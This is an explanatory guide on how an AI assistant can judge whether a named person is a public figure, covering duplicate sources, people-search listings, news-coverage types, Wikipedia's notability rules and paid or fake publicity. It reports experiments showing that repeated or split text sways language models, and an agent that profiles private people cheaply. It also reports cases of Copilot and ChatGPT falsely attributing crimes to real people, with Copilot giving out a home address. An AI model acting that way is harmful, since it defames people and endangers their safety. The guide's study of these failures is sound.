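Only the newspaper article needs much thought, because the reporter may have reworded the press release. If the article contains 12 names, dates and figures and 7 of them are missing from the release, 58% of these details are new. This is above the cut-off, but it doesn't show that the article is independent, since the median for articles that shared a source was 57% in the newspaper data. The article counts as independent because the reporter interviewed two patients whom the release does not mention. Corrand therefore has one independent source, and it concerns a single event at her work.

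Suppose that, among the same 1,000 people, of whom 200 are prominent, the search finds at least two independent sources for 130 of the prominent people (65%) and 40 of the 800 others (5%). These frequencies are invented too. Finding at least two sources then has a likelihood ratio of 0.65 ÷ 0.05 = 13, which raises the probability of prominence from 20% to about 76%. Finding fewer than two, as with Corrand, has a likelihood ratio of 0.35 ÷ 0.95, or about 0.37, which lowers the probability from 20% to about 8%.

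Merging independent sources makes a false-private error more likely, as when an assistant counts two newspapers' separate investigations of a county treasurer as one because they describe the same audit. Overlooking a copy of a press release makes a false-public error more likely, because the copy looks like a new source. This is easy to do when a release has many copies. The matching method above recognised 92% of lightly edited copies, so if a release has ten such copies, the chance of missing at least one is 1 − 0.92¹⁰, or about 57%.

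Liu, Zhou and Wang (2026) point out in *Record Grouping Controls Evidence Weight in Language Models* that independence also depends on the question. Two newspapers that each decide to profile the treasurer are two sources for her prominence, but if both take the amount of missing money from the auditors' report, they are only one source for that amount.

Removing copies loses a little information. When 40 newspapers run the same agency story, more people read the name than if one had run it, and some of their editors chose to run it. But other newspapers publish agency stories automatically, and search results rarely show which ones do. Wide circulation can also make a bystander briefly famous without making her a public figure, so it is safer to count the story once and treat its spread as a minor clue.

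### How language models treat repeated text

An assistant that skips this procedure relies on its language model to detect when ten pages come from only one or two sources. Experiments from 2026 suggest that many models don't do this reliably.

Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, along with reports from invented news outlets, and asked whether each claim was true. Given one report, Llama 3.2 accepted 6% of the claims and phi4 accepted 21%. Given three word-for-word copies from different outlets, they accepted 71% and 90%. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% with only one report. Exact copies affected Gemini 2.5 Pro less, raising its acceptance rate from 64% to 76%, a difference that could be chance. But it accepted every claim when the three reports used different wording.

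Llama 3.2 accepted none of the claims when all three copies came from one outlet, so its acceptance depended on the different outlet names. These results bear on private individuals because a model usually knows as little about them as it did about the invented people. People-search sites produce much the same pattern, with similar details under many site names.

Models tend to favor more credible sources, but repetition can override this preference. In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 openly available models pairs of conflicting facts about fictional people, places and things. Most models favored facts from government bodies and newspapers over those from individuals and social media accounts. But when a table of facts from one social media account appeared twice, all 13 favored it over the government's version. When the researchers instead attributed a single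 table to two accounts, the models mostly favored the government's version, which suggests that the repeated text mattered more than the number of people behind it. Instructing the models to ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough.

A model can also recognise the more reliable source but give it little weight. In *What Counts as Evidence?* (2026), three Qwen models identified the source with the more reliable history almost every time, yet swapping the two sources' histories changed their choices by at most 4 percentage points. Other models that were equally good at recognising the reliable source gave it much more weight.

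How a tool divides its results can also matter. Liu and colleagues gave four small models the same 160 words of evidence from one source, either as one record or as four. Splitting the text increased its influence on the models' answers by 10 to 33 percentage points. If larger models behave similarly, four short extracts from directories could outweigh one long newspaper profile with far more information about the person.

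The effect of repetition varies with the experimental set-up. In *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (2026), paraphrases of one document changed models' answers more often than the same number of distinct documents did, but distinct documents had more effect when there were only one or two. *How retriever redundancy and diversity impact RAG effectiveness* (2026) cites an experiment in which duplicating a search result word for word did not change the overall accuracy of answers. Repetition seems to do the most harm when the model has no prior knowledge of the subject.

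This evidence about assistants is indirect because the experiments tested which claims or answers models accept, and none tested how models judge a person's prominence. Most of the models were also small or have since been replaced by stronger ones. An assistant might do better, particularly if it opens the pages and reasons about where they came from, but there is no direct test of that.

Removing copies before the model judges a claim is safer than telling the model to discount them. When Metales and colleagues added a note that all the reports were reprints of one story, phi4 and Llama 3.2 hardly changed their answers, while Gemini 2.5 Pro overcorrected and rejected true claims as well. The researchers also tested removal by inserting claims into 15,084 real news articles and showing the models only one report from each group of detected copies. The share of false claims that phi4 accepted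 fell from around 60% to 9% when the copies were exact, and to 14% when they were reworded. The share of true claims it accepted fell by 2.4 percentage points.

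## Recognising people-search listings

Four of the ten results for Ilse Corrand, the invented nurse, were people-search listings, and none counted as an independent source. To set such pages aside, an assistant has to recognise them, usually from a title and a sentence or two of text. Knowing how the sites make these pages helps.

### How the pages come to exist

A people-search site first collects records in bulk. *Data Defense*, a 2024 study by the American consumer organisation Consumer Reports, lists public records, commercial data and social media as the usual sources. The site's software then groups the records that seem to belong to one person, files them under a name and inserts them into a template. The profile may include home addresses, phone numbers, past jobs, supposed relatives, divorces, lawsuits, bankruptcies and arrests. Some of it is free, but visitors often have to pay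 for the rest.

The free part works as an advertisement. The company running the site can't predict who will be looked up next, and an extra page costs it almost nothing, so it has good reason to publish one for every adult in its files.

The profiles contain many mistakes. Consumer Reports found outdated and incorrect details mixed with accurate ones. *Measuring the Accuracy and Effectiveness of PII Removal Services* (He, Snyder and colleagues, 2025) asked 25 people to check records that removal services had found for them on brokers' sites. These services are companies paid to get personal data taken down. Only 41% of the records were about the right person, 31% were about someone else, and the participants couldn't tell with the rest. Some of the error is the removal services', since they chose the records, but an assistant searching by name can also pick up records about the wrong person.

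People-search listings have the person's full name in the title and web address, so they rank especially well for rare names, which few other pages match as closely. The less that has been written about a person with a rare name, the larger the share of the results these listings take up. With a common name, more pages compete, and a site's index page for everybody called Peter Lund may appear instead of a page about one of them. Consumer Reports chose the people-search sites it studied partly because they were the most likely to appear on the first page of a Google search.

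Several sites often repeat the same data because brokers buy from each other. EasyOptOuts, a removal service in the Consumer Reports study, removes data from 134 brokers directly, which leads to removals at 42 more that get their data from those brokers. If four sites list the same misspelt street for Corrand, they probably share a supplier.

### Why a listing is such weak evidence

People-search sites create pages about people whether or not anyone is interested in them. Private individuals are therefore about as likely as prominent people to have a page, so finding one is almost no evidence of prominence (the likelihood ratio is close to 1).

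In an invented example using the same 1,000 people as before, 200 of whom are prominent, a search finds at least one listing for 176 of the prominent people (88%) and 736 of the 800 others (92%). The rate is lower for prominent people because they have more reason to get their listings removed. The likelihood ratio is 0.88 ÷ 0.92, or about 0.96, so finding a listing lowers the probability that someone is prominent from 20% to about 19%.

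An assistant can still overestimate the probability if it applies a ratio near one repeatedly. If each listing had a ratio of 1.1 and the assistant treated ten of them as separate pieces of evidence, it would multiply the odds by 1.1¹⁰, or about 2.6, and raise the probability from 20% to 39%. But all ten exist because these sites list nearly everyone, so together they provide little more evidence than one.

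Listings can help a little in sorting results by person. An index page headed "14 people named Peter Lund" suggests that many people share the name, although the sites sometimes split one person into two profiles.

### How many listings an ordinary person has

In 2023, Consumer Reports looked for 32 volunteers on 13 people-search sites and found 379 listings, an average of 11.8 per person. One of the people who worked on the study wrote in a Privacy Guides forum thread titled *Consumer Reports* that the number per person ranged from 10 to 13. Homeowners averaged 11.5 listings and renters 12.2, so even owning property made little difference to how many sites listed a person.

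The volunteers lived in New York or California and were not a random sample. The researchers left out anyone who had already opted out of such sites, had moved within the previous two years or had a very common surname. These exclusions probably made listings easier to find. Adults who move often or have few records in their own name may have fewer listings.

A newer study by He and colleagues, with 71 participants in the United States, gives a similar order of magnitude. Kanary, one of the four removal services they tested, found an average of 14.6 records per user, though some of those records may have belonged to other people.

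So thirteen sites are enough to fill a list of ten results for a person nobody has ever written about. But Consumer Reports searched the sites directly and did not count how many of the listings a search engine would show. No one has directly measured how many listings appear in the results that assistants receive, and the number probably varies a good deal between search tools.

### Marks in the title and extract

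A typical title would be "Ilse Corrand, 52, Dayton OH: Phone, Address, Relatives", followed by the name of the site. The extract might read "Ilse Corrand may also have lived in Akron. View her full report, including public records." Several things give the page away:

- The title joins a name to an age or a town and then names kinds of data instead of an event.
- The extract is a row of fields, often in the same order for everyone.
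- Words such as "may" and "possible" cover for uncertain matching.
- The page offers more for a click or a payment.
- Nothing has happened. Corrand has an age and some addresses, but she doesn't do anything.

A quick test is to put another name into the text and see whether it still fits. The extract above would fit any woman in Ohio, unlike a newspaper's sentence about two patients who missed their second dose before Corrand opened her clinic.

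Other kinds of page pass the same test, and an assistant should treat most of them in much the same way.

| Kind of page | Typical title or extract | Who gets one |
| --- | --- | --- |
| People-search listing | Age, town, relatives, "view full report" | Almost every adult |
| Professional contact database | Job title, employer, partly hidden email address | Most people with an office job at a firm that has a website |
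| Alumni page | Name, school, "Class of 1994" | Everyone in the year group, or everyone who registered |
| Automatic profile | "Papers by", "companies directed by", with a count | Anyone with one entry in the underlying database |

The last three are slightly more informative because not quite everyone qualifies. A contact database may give Maren Tolvik's job as "County Treasurer", which is a good reason to look for her on the county's own site. It doesn't prove that she holds the post, since people change jobs and these databases can be out of date. An automatic profile with one paper shows that its subject has published something and gives a research field to search in. An alumni page can also reflect a real selection if it lists "Distinguished graduates" rather than everyone in the "Class of 1994".

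The opposite mistake is to discard an official page because it resembles a listing. A county's page for its treasurer also has a name, phone number and street address in a template. Unlike a listing, it identifies someone the county appointed or certified to a post that only one person holds at a time. An assistant that discards every page with an address will miss some of the best evidence and make false-private errors.

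A list of people-search sites to drop automatically would help with the best-known ones, but there are too many others for a list to be enough. He et al. put the number of data brokers at about 5,000, though not all of them publish pages about individuals. They combined the coverage lists of ten removal services and found 1,759 different brokers, only ten of which appeared on every list. Since even these specialist services cover such different sites, an assistant will also need to recognise the pages by their form.

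### Detailed profiles of people who are not famous

Listings are only part of what a search can find about a private individual. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built an AI agent, a program that searches and reads pages over many steps, to test how much it could learn about someone from a name and an affiliation. In *Profiling for Pennies*, they report over 90% accuracy within ten minutes for less than three dollars.

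Those figures come from different runs. The first experiment covered 30 consenting first authors from a computer science conference, and human reviewers checked each fact. With Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, the agent found about 96 facts per person in about 21 minutes for under three dollars, and 93% of the facts were accurate. With OpenAI's GPT-4o, it took about five minutes and reached 92% accuracy, but the model refused the task in 30% of cases. Human experts took 18 minutes and found about 15 facts, all correct.

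Chen and colleagues acknowledge that computer scientists leave unusually good records online, so they ran a second study with 30 volunteers of various ages and occupations, who checked the findings about themselves. This time the agent used GPT-4.1 and found about 68 facts per person in six minutes, and the volunteers confirmed 92% of them. Three quarters of the volunteers said some of the information had been published without their consent.

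The second study matters more for judging prominence. Its volunteers were not chosen for being well known, yet an agent could write a few pages about each of them. The amount of material an assistant finds about someone mostly reflects how long it looked, but the assistant may take it as a sign that the person is a public figure. GPT-4o with an ordinary web search found about eight facts for each of the computer scientists, while the agent running on the same model found 70.

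This evidence is indirect, because Chen and colleagues didn't measure how prominent their subjects were or ask a model to judge it. Each group had only 30 people. The sources they describe were mainly university and academic pages, LinkedIn and similar sites, so the study provides little evidence about people-search listings. The models are now old, and newer ones may find more or refuse more often.

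### The filing cabinet and the website

Much of what a people-search site sells was public before the site existed. In *Dear Chatbots*, Sherman (2026), a scholar in residence at the privacy group EPIC, argues that this doesn't make the online version harmless. Sherman wrote this after Futurism found that one chatbot gave out home addresses.

Sherman argues that digitising a record changes the risk to the person, even though the words stay the same, because it takes less effort to find. To read a paper record in a government filing cabinet, a stranger must know roughly where the person lives, travel to the right building, follow the office's procedures and perhaps wait. Once a broker has digitised the record, linked it to a name and put it up for sale, the stranger needs only the name, sometimes an approximate age, and a few dollars. Stalkers and attackers have used such sites to find their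 victims.

The usual reply is that the data are already public. Sherman says the large American AI companies have consistently defended a right to collect anything they can call "publicly available". The reply has some merit, because open records let residents check who bought land from the county or how a court treated a defendant, and allowing records to stay open only if they are hard to reach favours people with time and money. Withholding an address may also achieve little if the user can find it with one more search.

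The reply is more convincing for the treasurer's audit than for the receptionist's eviction. Both were public, but hardly anyone would have gone to a courthouse to read about the eviction, and it isn't clear that the few who would have are the people who should. In Chen and colleagues' survey, 60 people rated conclusions assembled from many sources as more invasive than inferences from a single one. They disagreed widely about whether looking into public information is an invasion at all.

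The effort of looking up records by hand was also some evidence of prominence. A reporter who spent a morning at the courthouse reading one person's file must have thought that person worth the trouble. A data broker copies all the files without choosing anyone in particular, so a listing doesn't show that anyone thought the person worth looking up.

### Differences between countries

Most of this evidence comes from the United States. He and colleagues recruited only American residents because the data broker industry is mainly based there, and left other countries to later research. The evidence lacks comparisons of how many listings people have in different countries.

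People-search sites depend on records available in bulk, and countries differ in what they release. Sweden's records are unusually open, and websites there have long listed the addresses and ages of most adults. In the rest of the European Union, data protection law generally makes it harder to publish a page about every resident without a good reason.

A full list of results is therefore stronger evidence of prominence in a country without people-search sites. In the earlier example, a full list of ten had a likelihood ratio of only 1.2, largely because people-search sites filled the lists of private individuals. Suppose that in a country without such sites, 160 of the 200 prominent people (80%) and 128 of the 800 others (16%) have a full list. The ratio is then 5, and a full list raises the probability of prominence from 20% to about 56% instead of 23%. An assistant that learned from American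 results will undervalue a full list in such a country. If it compares people across borders, it may also rank a receptionist in Ohio above the mayor of a small Austrian town.

### What removal does to the footprint

People can ask for their listings to be removed, but many stay up. In the Consumer Reports study, seven paid services removed 117 of 332 listings (35%) within four months. The best removed 68% and the worst 4%. The researchers also filled in the opt-out forms themselves for four volunteers, which removed 33 of 47 listings (70%). Those volunteers still had an average of 3.5 listings each, compared with 7.7 for the customers of the paid services. In a study by He and colleagues, the four services tested removed about 48% of each participant's records in a month.

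California's privacy law made no visible difference in 2023. About 36% of the Californians' listings came down, compared with 43% of the New Yorkers', although New York had no comparable law. California has since built a central system, the Delete Request and Opt-out Platform (DROP), which opened to residents in January 2026. Registered brokers had to start processing requests on August 1.

A resident submits one request, and each broker compares scrambled versions of the resident's details with its own records. According to CalPrivacy's *DROP Data Broker Deletions, How Do They Work?* (2026), a broker that finds a match must delete the data unless the law lets it keep them; if the details match several people, the broker may keep the data but can no longer sell or share them. Brokers must collect new requests at least every 45 days, which a new law cuts to 30 days from January 2027, according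 to Fox Rothschild's *California SB 923 Expands CCPA Deletion Rights* (2026). Brokers that fail to process requests face a penalty of $200 per request per day, according to Mondaq's *California’s DROP Enforcement Phase Is Live*.

Smalley (2026) reports in *California privacy agency director Kemp to leave after two-year tenure* that by November 24, 2026, more than 600,000 Californians were using DROP, with an average of more than 200 deletions each. These users are only about 1.5% of the state's roughly 39 million residents.

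It is also unclear how many of these deletions affect a search for someone's name. Many brokers hold marketing data that no search engine displays, so 200 deletions could remove two listings or ten. Tobin (2026), in *The Fine Print*, a privacy company's blog, points out that the brokers report the deletions themselves, and that the count leaves out sites that never registered, cached pages and records from government files. Independent audits of the brokers won't begin until 2028.

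The treatment of public records may matter most. CalPrivacy's *DROP FAQ* (2026) gives public-record information as a common example of data that brokers may keep. People-search sites rely heavily on such records, so DROP could have less effect on their pages than on an advertiser's database. Connecticut has gone further. Since October 1, 2026, its law has defined "publicly available" more narrowly and given people more power to delete profiles built from public information, according to Katten's *Data Privacy and AI Regulatory Quick Clicks* (2026).

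Successful removal makes the results easier for an assistant to interpret. If Tolvik the treasurer gets six listings taken down, results about her office and the audit remain, and reports that had been in eleventh or twelfth place may move into the top ten. Very little is left if the receptionist does the same. But the assistant can't see who has used DROP or paid a removal service, so it shouldn't infer much from the absence of listings. The person may be young, live abroad or have worked to get their listings removed. Because the removal may have been deliberate, an assistant that finds no listings for a private individual should not look for older copies.

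## Telling news coverage from pages that only carry the name

After an assistant sets aside people-search listings, it may still have very little coverage, meaning pages in which an independent publisher writes about the person in some detail. A result from a newspaper's website doesn't show that a journalist wrote about the person, because the site also holds race results, death notices, advertisements and the names of its own reporters. For *Your Two Weeks of Fame and Your Grandmother's*, Cook, Das Sarma and colleagues (2012) checked 50 random items from Google's archive of news articles by hand and found that 16 were advertisements, sports scores, readers' comments or other things that weren't news.

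### Kinds of page, from strong evidence to weak

A search for "Maren Tolvik" could return any of the invented extracts below, though they concern several different women of that name.

| Kind of page | Invented extract | What it shows about prominence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Official page for a post | "Office of the County Treasurer: Maren Tolvik. Term ends 2028." | Strong evidence of a public role, even if few people know her name |
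| Profile or investigation | "Maren Tolvik took over the county's finances two years ago. The Courier reviewed 600 payments she has approved since." | Strong evidence, because a publisher spent time and money on her in particular |
| Report with the person as a main actor | "Treasurer Maren Tolvik moved $2.1 million without board approval, state auditors found." | Strong if she acts in a public role, much weaker if something merely happened to her |
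| Quotation | "'Rates may rise again by spring,' said Maren Tolvik, who teaches economics at the college." | Some evidence if reporters keep returning to her, very little if it happened once |
| Byline | "By Maren Tolvik. A 41-year-old man admitted on Monday that he had defrauded two widows." | She writes for this publisher. The story is about someone else |
| Press release | "Brightwater Dental is pleased to welcome Maren Tolvik to its front desk." | Her employer wanted publicity. It may name a job worth checking elsewhere |
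| Passing mention | "Maren Tolvik, Joe Pell and about 40 other residents watched the ribbon-cutting." | Almost nothing |
| Court record | "Tolvik, Maren, defendant. Eviction. Case closed." | Almost nothing, since this can happen to anyone |
| Sports result or death notice | "212. Maren Tolvik, F40, 2:11:36." "Maren Tolvik, 81, beloved aunt, died at home on Sunday." | Almost nothing, since every finisher gets a line and most families can buy a notice |
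| Paid placement | "Maren Tolvik is a visionary entrepreneur redefining the future of wellness." | Somebody paid for it |

Looking at what the person does in the sentence helps to place a page in this table. Tolvik moves money in the audit report, only watches at the ribbon-cutting, and takes no part in the fraud case, which she wrote about for the newspaper. Her name in a headline is a good sign that the article covers her, because an editor expected readers to recognise the name or care about it. A headline without her name is much weaker evidence that it doesn't, since a local paper may well write "County treasurer moved $2.1 million" and name her further down.

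Search extracts can make strong evidence look weak. The extract from a 3,000-word investigation may show only "Tolvik did not return calls", so the assistant should open the page whenever the title suggests the story could be about her.

Quotations vary most in value, because reporters quote people for different reasons. A shopper quoted on egg prices happened to be near the reporter. A press officer may appear in a hundred stories, always speaking for somebody else. But if reporters from five publishers have called the same engineer about bridge failures over ten years, they evidently regard her as an authority.

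Obituaries also need checking. A family usually writes and pays for a death notice, while an editor chooses the subject of a newspaper's own obituary, often for a long career that the article summarises. Both can begin with a name, an age and a cause of death. The number of stories after a death is a less useful sign of prominence. *Postmortem memory of public figures in news and social media* (2021), a study of 2,362 people, found that news mentions of a public figure rise by about 9,400% on average at death and then fade quickly. A search in the week of the death will make almost any public figure look much more prominent than a search a year earlier or later.

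### Wikipedia's notability rule

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have long had to make a similar judgement when they decide who should have an article. Under Wikipedia's notability guideline, they presume that a subject merits one if it has received "significant coverage in reliable sources that are independent of the subject". They read the terms as follows:

- Coverage is significant if it deals with the subject directly and in detail, though the subject need not be the main topic. A book-length history of IBM qualifies for IBM. A sentence in an article about Bill Clinton that names his high-school jazz band doesn't qualify for the band.
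- A reliable source has enough editorial integrity for editors to trust it as evidence.
- An independent source has no connection with the subject, which rules out press releases, advertisements, autobiographies and the subject's own website.
- Sources should also be secondary, meaning that the writer stands at some distance from the events instead of taking part in them or recording them officially.

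Editors generally expect several such sources and usually count multiple publications from one organisation as a single source. Sources can be in any language and don't have to be online. Routine announcements and sports reports don't count as significant, and neither do news reports without critical analysis, however many there are.

Wikipedia editors generally write about an event rather than a person if reliable sources cover the person only in connection with that event and the person is likely to keep a low profile. *What is one event*, a Wikipedia essay, applies this rule to people with minor roles in major events or major roles in minor ones. The largest events are an exception. Another Wikipedia essay, *Big events make key participants notable*, argues that a separate article on the person becomes justified as the event and the person's part in it grow.

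A brief burst of news coverage doesn't establish prominence, even if each outlet chose the story independently. In June 2025, an editor made this argument on the talk page for Wikipedia's notability guideline, saying that a subject in the news for only a week doesn't qualify. An assistant should count independent sources, but that count wouldn't show how brief the coverage was.

An assistant can use the tests for detail and independence almost unchanged, and the rule on single events helps it avoid a common way of mistaking a private person for a public one. It can also follow editors in separating whether someone gets an article from what the article includes, which other policies govern. Even after an assistant has established that Tolvik is treasurer, it still has to leave out her home address.

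Wikipedia's rule on primary sources works poorly for AI assistants. Under its guideline *Notability (people)*, primary sources don't help prove that someone is notable. But the county's page about its treasurer is a primary source, and such a page had a likelihood ratio of 50 in the earlier example. Wikipedia's editors need enough material for a whole article, while an assistant needs to know whether this woman holds the office.

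Wikipedia's threshold is also too high for this purpose. Under *Notability (events)*, for instance, editors look for coverage in sources of national or global scope. Few county treasurers would have enough coverage for a biography, though voters have good reason to ask about them. Editors describe Wikipedia as a lagging indicator because it covers subjects only after the outside world has noticed them, so it would miss a newly appointed water board member.

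Wikipedia also treats notability as permanent. That suits an encyclopedia, which should keep its article on a politician who retired in 1974. Permanent notability is harder to defend for someone who sat on a town council for two years in her twenties and has run a bakery ever since. Her council votes are still public business, but they are a poor reason to treat her present life as public.

### Martin Bernklau and the misread byline

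In August 2024, Martin Bernklau, a German journalist who had covered trials at his local court for decades, typed his name and his town, Tübingen, into Microsoft's assistant Copilot to see how it handled his articles (the AI Incident Database's *Martin Bernklau* dates the incident to August 16). According to heise online's *Copilot turns a court reporter into a child molester*, Copilot answered that a 54-year-old Martin Bernklau had faced charges of abusing children and had confessed. It also described him as an escapee from a psychiatric institution and a man who cheated widows. These were all descriptions of defendants in cases he had reported.

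When Bernklau asked whether he was really a convicted father, Copilot replied that it was "unfortunate that someone with such a criminal past has a family", according to a television report transcribed by alugha, a video translation company. Copilot also gave out his address, his telephone number and directions to his home. It would have been wrong to share these even if he had been famous, and sharing them alongside the false claim that he had been convicted of child abuse could have put him in danger.

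In Nieman Lab's *A courts reporter wrote about a few trials* (2024), Simon Thorne, a computing lecturer at Cardiff Metropolitan University, attributes the error to the model's training data. The data presumably included Bernklau's articles, and his name often appeared there near words for abuse and fraud, so the model produced those words when somebody asked about him. In the television interview, Bernd Korz, alugha's chief executive, pointed out that Copilot also combines a language model with results from Microsoft's search engine, Bing. Both men were reasoning from outside Microsoft, and the error could have come from the training data, the search results, or both.

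Search extracts make this mistake easy. "Martin Bernklau, Tübingen. The 54-year-old confessed and said he was ashamed" looks like a statement about one man, particularly after the tool has removed the layout that sets a byline apart. Other innocent people are also named beside crimes. heise online mentions lawyers and judges, and the same is true of police officers, expert witnesses and victims. An assistant should not attribute a crime to someone until it has found a sentence that states what that person did.

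The claims proved hard to remove. Prosecutors rejected Bernklau's criminal complaint because no real person had written the statements. The claims disappeared after a data protection office contacted Microsoft, but returned three days later. The Decoder's *Microsoft's Copilot falsely accuses court reporter of crimes he covered* describes a later test in which Copilot correctly reported the controversy but cited videos about the Nuremberg trials and a footballer singing the national anthem. By late September, Microsoft had set up an automatic reply stating that Bernklau was innocent.

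That November, Bernklau told Kelsey-Sugg and Carrick (2024, *AI hallucinations caused artificial intelligence to falsely describe these people as criminals*) that Copilot, ChatGPT and other tools now blocked his name completely. Microsoft had not responded to his lawyer's demand that it stop, and he was unsure whether to sue, because a case could take years and cost a lot. There seem to be no later reports of a lawsuit or settlement.

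The block protects him from the false accusations, but it also creates a false-private error. A reader looking for his cultural criticism gets nothing, although he publishes it under his own name.

ChatGPT made a similar mistake about Brian Hood, the mayor of an Australian shire. Fortune (2023) reported that, according to Hood's constituents, ChatGPT's answers described him as having served time in prison for bribery, when he was the whistleblower who had reported the bribes. Hood later dropped his legal action because of the cost. The American radio host Mark Walters took OpenAI to court after a user received a ChatGPT answer saying that he had embezzled money from a gun-rights organisation. Mondaq's *When ChatGPT Lies* explains that a Georgia court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025, partly because the company warns users that answers may be wrong.

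These cases, which involve assistants from 2023 and 2024, are direct evidence that assistants have confused people's roles, with serious results. They don't show how often this happens, and no test appears to have measured how often current assistants mistake a byline for coverage of its author.

A milder form of this error affects only the judgment of prominence. Suppose a search for an invented reporter, Anke Rosvald, returns eight court reports she wrote, her newspaper's staff page and a notice of a talk at a library. None of the ten results is independent writing about her, but an assistant that saw her name on eight newspaper articles could easily take her for a major figure. The results do show that she has a job whose published work is open to comment, so the assistant should discuss the accuracy of her court reporting if a user asks about it. She may also be prominent among journalists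 if other publishers have profiled her or argued with her work.

### People known for one event

Suppose a warehouse worker named Joel Harstad posts a complaint about a hotel and millions of people share it. Six publishers interview him separately, and a search for his name returns ten results, all about him. A search for Tolvik the treasurer returns five stories from one county newspaper. If the assistant counts independent sources, it finds six for Harstad and one for Tolvik.

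The dates and subjects of the stories give a better picture. All of Harstad's stories appeared within nine days in March 2022 and concern one post. Tolvik's appeared over 22 months and cover a budget, a bond sale, the state audit and a quarrel with the school board, all connected to Tolvik's role as treasurer. A list of results can hide this difference because extracts often lack dates. Years later, Harstad's stories may still fill the top ten results simply because nobody has written about him since.

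Names usually appear in newspapers in short bursts. Cook and colleagues used more than 60 million English-language articles to measure how long names stayed in the news between 1895 and 2010. In one measure, they took the longest run of dates in which a name never went seven days without a mention. The median run was 7 days, and it had not changed in a century. For names whose run peaked in 2005–2009, only 1% of runs lasted longer than 101 days. Among the 0.1% of names with the most mentions in a year, the median was 113 days.

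The median for everyone who gets into a newspaper is probably even shorter, since the researchers left out names with fewer than ten mentions and runs of less than two days. But an assistant should not copy their measure directly, because Tolvik appears every few months and her longest unbroken run may be only two days, shorter than Harstad's. The two differ in the time between their first and last stories and in the number of separate occasions they were covered in between.

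van de Rijt, Shor and colleagues (2013), in *Only 15 Minutes?*, followed names over longer periods. They took names that were absent from an archive of 13 American newspapers from 1977 to 1991 and appeared for the first time before 1999, then tracked each for a decade after its first year. Names that only one to four of the newspapers ever mentioned received virtually all their coverage in the first year, often in a single week. Names that reached eight or more papers typically gained coverage over the years and kept it. The names in between were a mixture of these two patterns.

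Grouping names by how many papers ever mentioned them partly produces the result, because more papers have a chance to write about someone with a long career. But the researchers found the same broad pattern when they grouped names by their busiest year, quarter or month instead. In their larger collection of about 2,200 news sources, about 96% of the coverage of names with at least 100 mentions in 2008 went to names that had already been in the news three or more years earlier.

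This supports using the duration of coverage as evidence of lasting prominence, but the number of newspapers is a poor test for local officials. The archive consisted mostly of large city papers, so a treasurer whom one county paper had covered for twenty years would have seemed to have no lasting fame, if the archive included her at all. Most of the data also come from before social media became a main source of news, so they are only indirect evidence about viral posts.

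A small study of Wikipedia traffic, *Temporal evolution of notoriety of Wikipedia pages with origin in social networks* (2017), suggests that sudden online interest fades as quickly as it arises. It compared visits to Meryl Streep's page after a widely discussed speech with visits to the British actor John Hurt's page after his death. Traffic to both pages fell back in about a week. Hurt's peak was almost three times as high, probably because more people had to look him up. A less famous person can therefore get a larger spike in attention.

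We can add duration to the earlier invented example, in which 130 prominent people and 40 others had at least two independent sources (a 76% probability of prominence). Suppose we count only lasting prominence, and the stories span more than a year and cover more than one subject for 104 of the 130 prominent people and 6 of the 40 others. Of the 110 people with this broader record, 104 are prominent, or about 95%. Of the remaining 60, whose coverage was one burst or concerned one subject, 26 are prominent, or about 43%. Such limited coverage is still some evidence of prominence, but the person is more likely than not an ordinary private individual.

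Duration can mislead when one event stays in the news. News outlets may return to a murder at the arrest, the trial, the appeal and every tenth anniversary, and the victim's sister may appear in every story without ever having taken a public role. The range of subjects is a better guide in such cases, and an assistant should be cautious when it is very narrow, even if the stories span decades.

Some people do move from one event into public life. Van de Rijt and colleagues give the example of a reality-show contestant who becomes a presenter. Likewise, the murder victim's sister might found a campaign and testify for a change in the law. Her stories then begin to cover bills, elections and fundraising, and she appears in them because of what she chose to do. That makes the campaign, though not the rest of her life, public business. (Courts in some countries recognise a similar, limited kind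 of public figure.)

Bernklau has the opposite problem. He had published for decades, but much of the coverage of him now concerns one week in August 2024. An assistant that sees only those stories could conclude that he is known for a single incident or, if the extracts are badly cut, for the accusation itself.

### Press releases and paid articles

A burst of news coverage at least means that journalists took an interest. Press releases and paid articles can give someone a long record online even if no journalist was interested, so Wikipedia's editors look for people who wrote about the subject "without incentive, promotion, or other influence" from anyone connected with it.

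Most press releases are easy to recognise. The organisation is "pleased to announce" something, the only quotations come from its own staff, and a paragraph about the company follows. Paid articles are harder to recognise because the buyer wants them to look like journalism, and a label such as "sponsored" or "partner content" may be in a banner that the tool leaves out of the text. A reader can often still identify them by the writing, which praises the person at length but names no dated event that could be checked and includes no disagreement.

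Buyers can go as far as inventing a persona, as in a scheme that ProPublica uncovered in 2022. *Real Money, Fake Musicians: Inside a Million-Dollar Instagram Verification Scheme* (Silverman and Fortis, 2022) describes Martin Jugenburg, a Toronto plastic surgeon with more than 150,000 Instagram followers who wanted the platform's badge for verified accounts. In roughly a dozen sponsored posts, and on the music services Spotify, Apple Music and Deezer, he became "DJ Dr. 6ix", a producer of house music. The persona got him the badge, although the article calls it unconvincing.

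According to a summary by Entrepreneur, hundreds of people obtained badges this way within a year, and the process cost $25,000 and took about 45 days. The organisers created artist profiles, fake news articles and Google knowledge panels, the boxes of facts that Google shows beside its results. Clients posed in recording studios, and some of the uploaded tracks were plain electronic beats or silence (Fortune, 2022). After the reporting, Meta, which owns Instagram, banned the two alleged organisers and removed hundreds of accounts (Meriwether, *Influencers are using fake musician accounts to get verified on Instagram*).

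The evidence for DJ Dr. 6ix consisted of about fifteen pages. The organisers had made or bought all of them, so none was an independent source, and a knowledge panel built from such pages would add no independent evidence. An assistant could also have looked for the usual signs of a working musician, such as concert listings, reviews and mentions by other artists.

The false pages could also hide real ones. Ontario's medical regulator suspended Jugenburg's licence for six months in 2021 after he admitted filming patients. Prospective patients have good reason to know that, and the sponsored posts about music made it harder to find. An assistant that relied on those posts would have overrated his prominence as a musician and missed the conduct that made part of his professional life a matter of public concern.

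### What a verification badge shows

At the time, Meta said the badge confirmed that an account was "the authentic presence of the public figure, celebrity or brand it represents" (quoted in Poynter's *I’ll take a little blue checkmark, please*, 2022). This combined two claims, that the account was genuine and that its owner was well known. Instagram's rules asked for evidence such as articles in several news sources and excluded paid content. The fake musicians used paid articles as evidence and hid the fact that they were paid for.

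Other platforms used different tests for verification. Twitter's 2021 rules required an account to be authentic, notable and active, with separate notability standards for fields such as politics, journalism and sport. YouTube let channels apply once they had 100,000 subscribers, a measure of audience size that requires no newspaper articles. Twitter, now X, and Meta have since begun selling badges by subscription.

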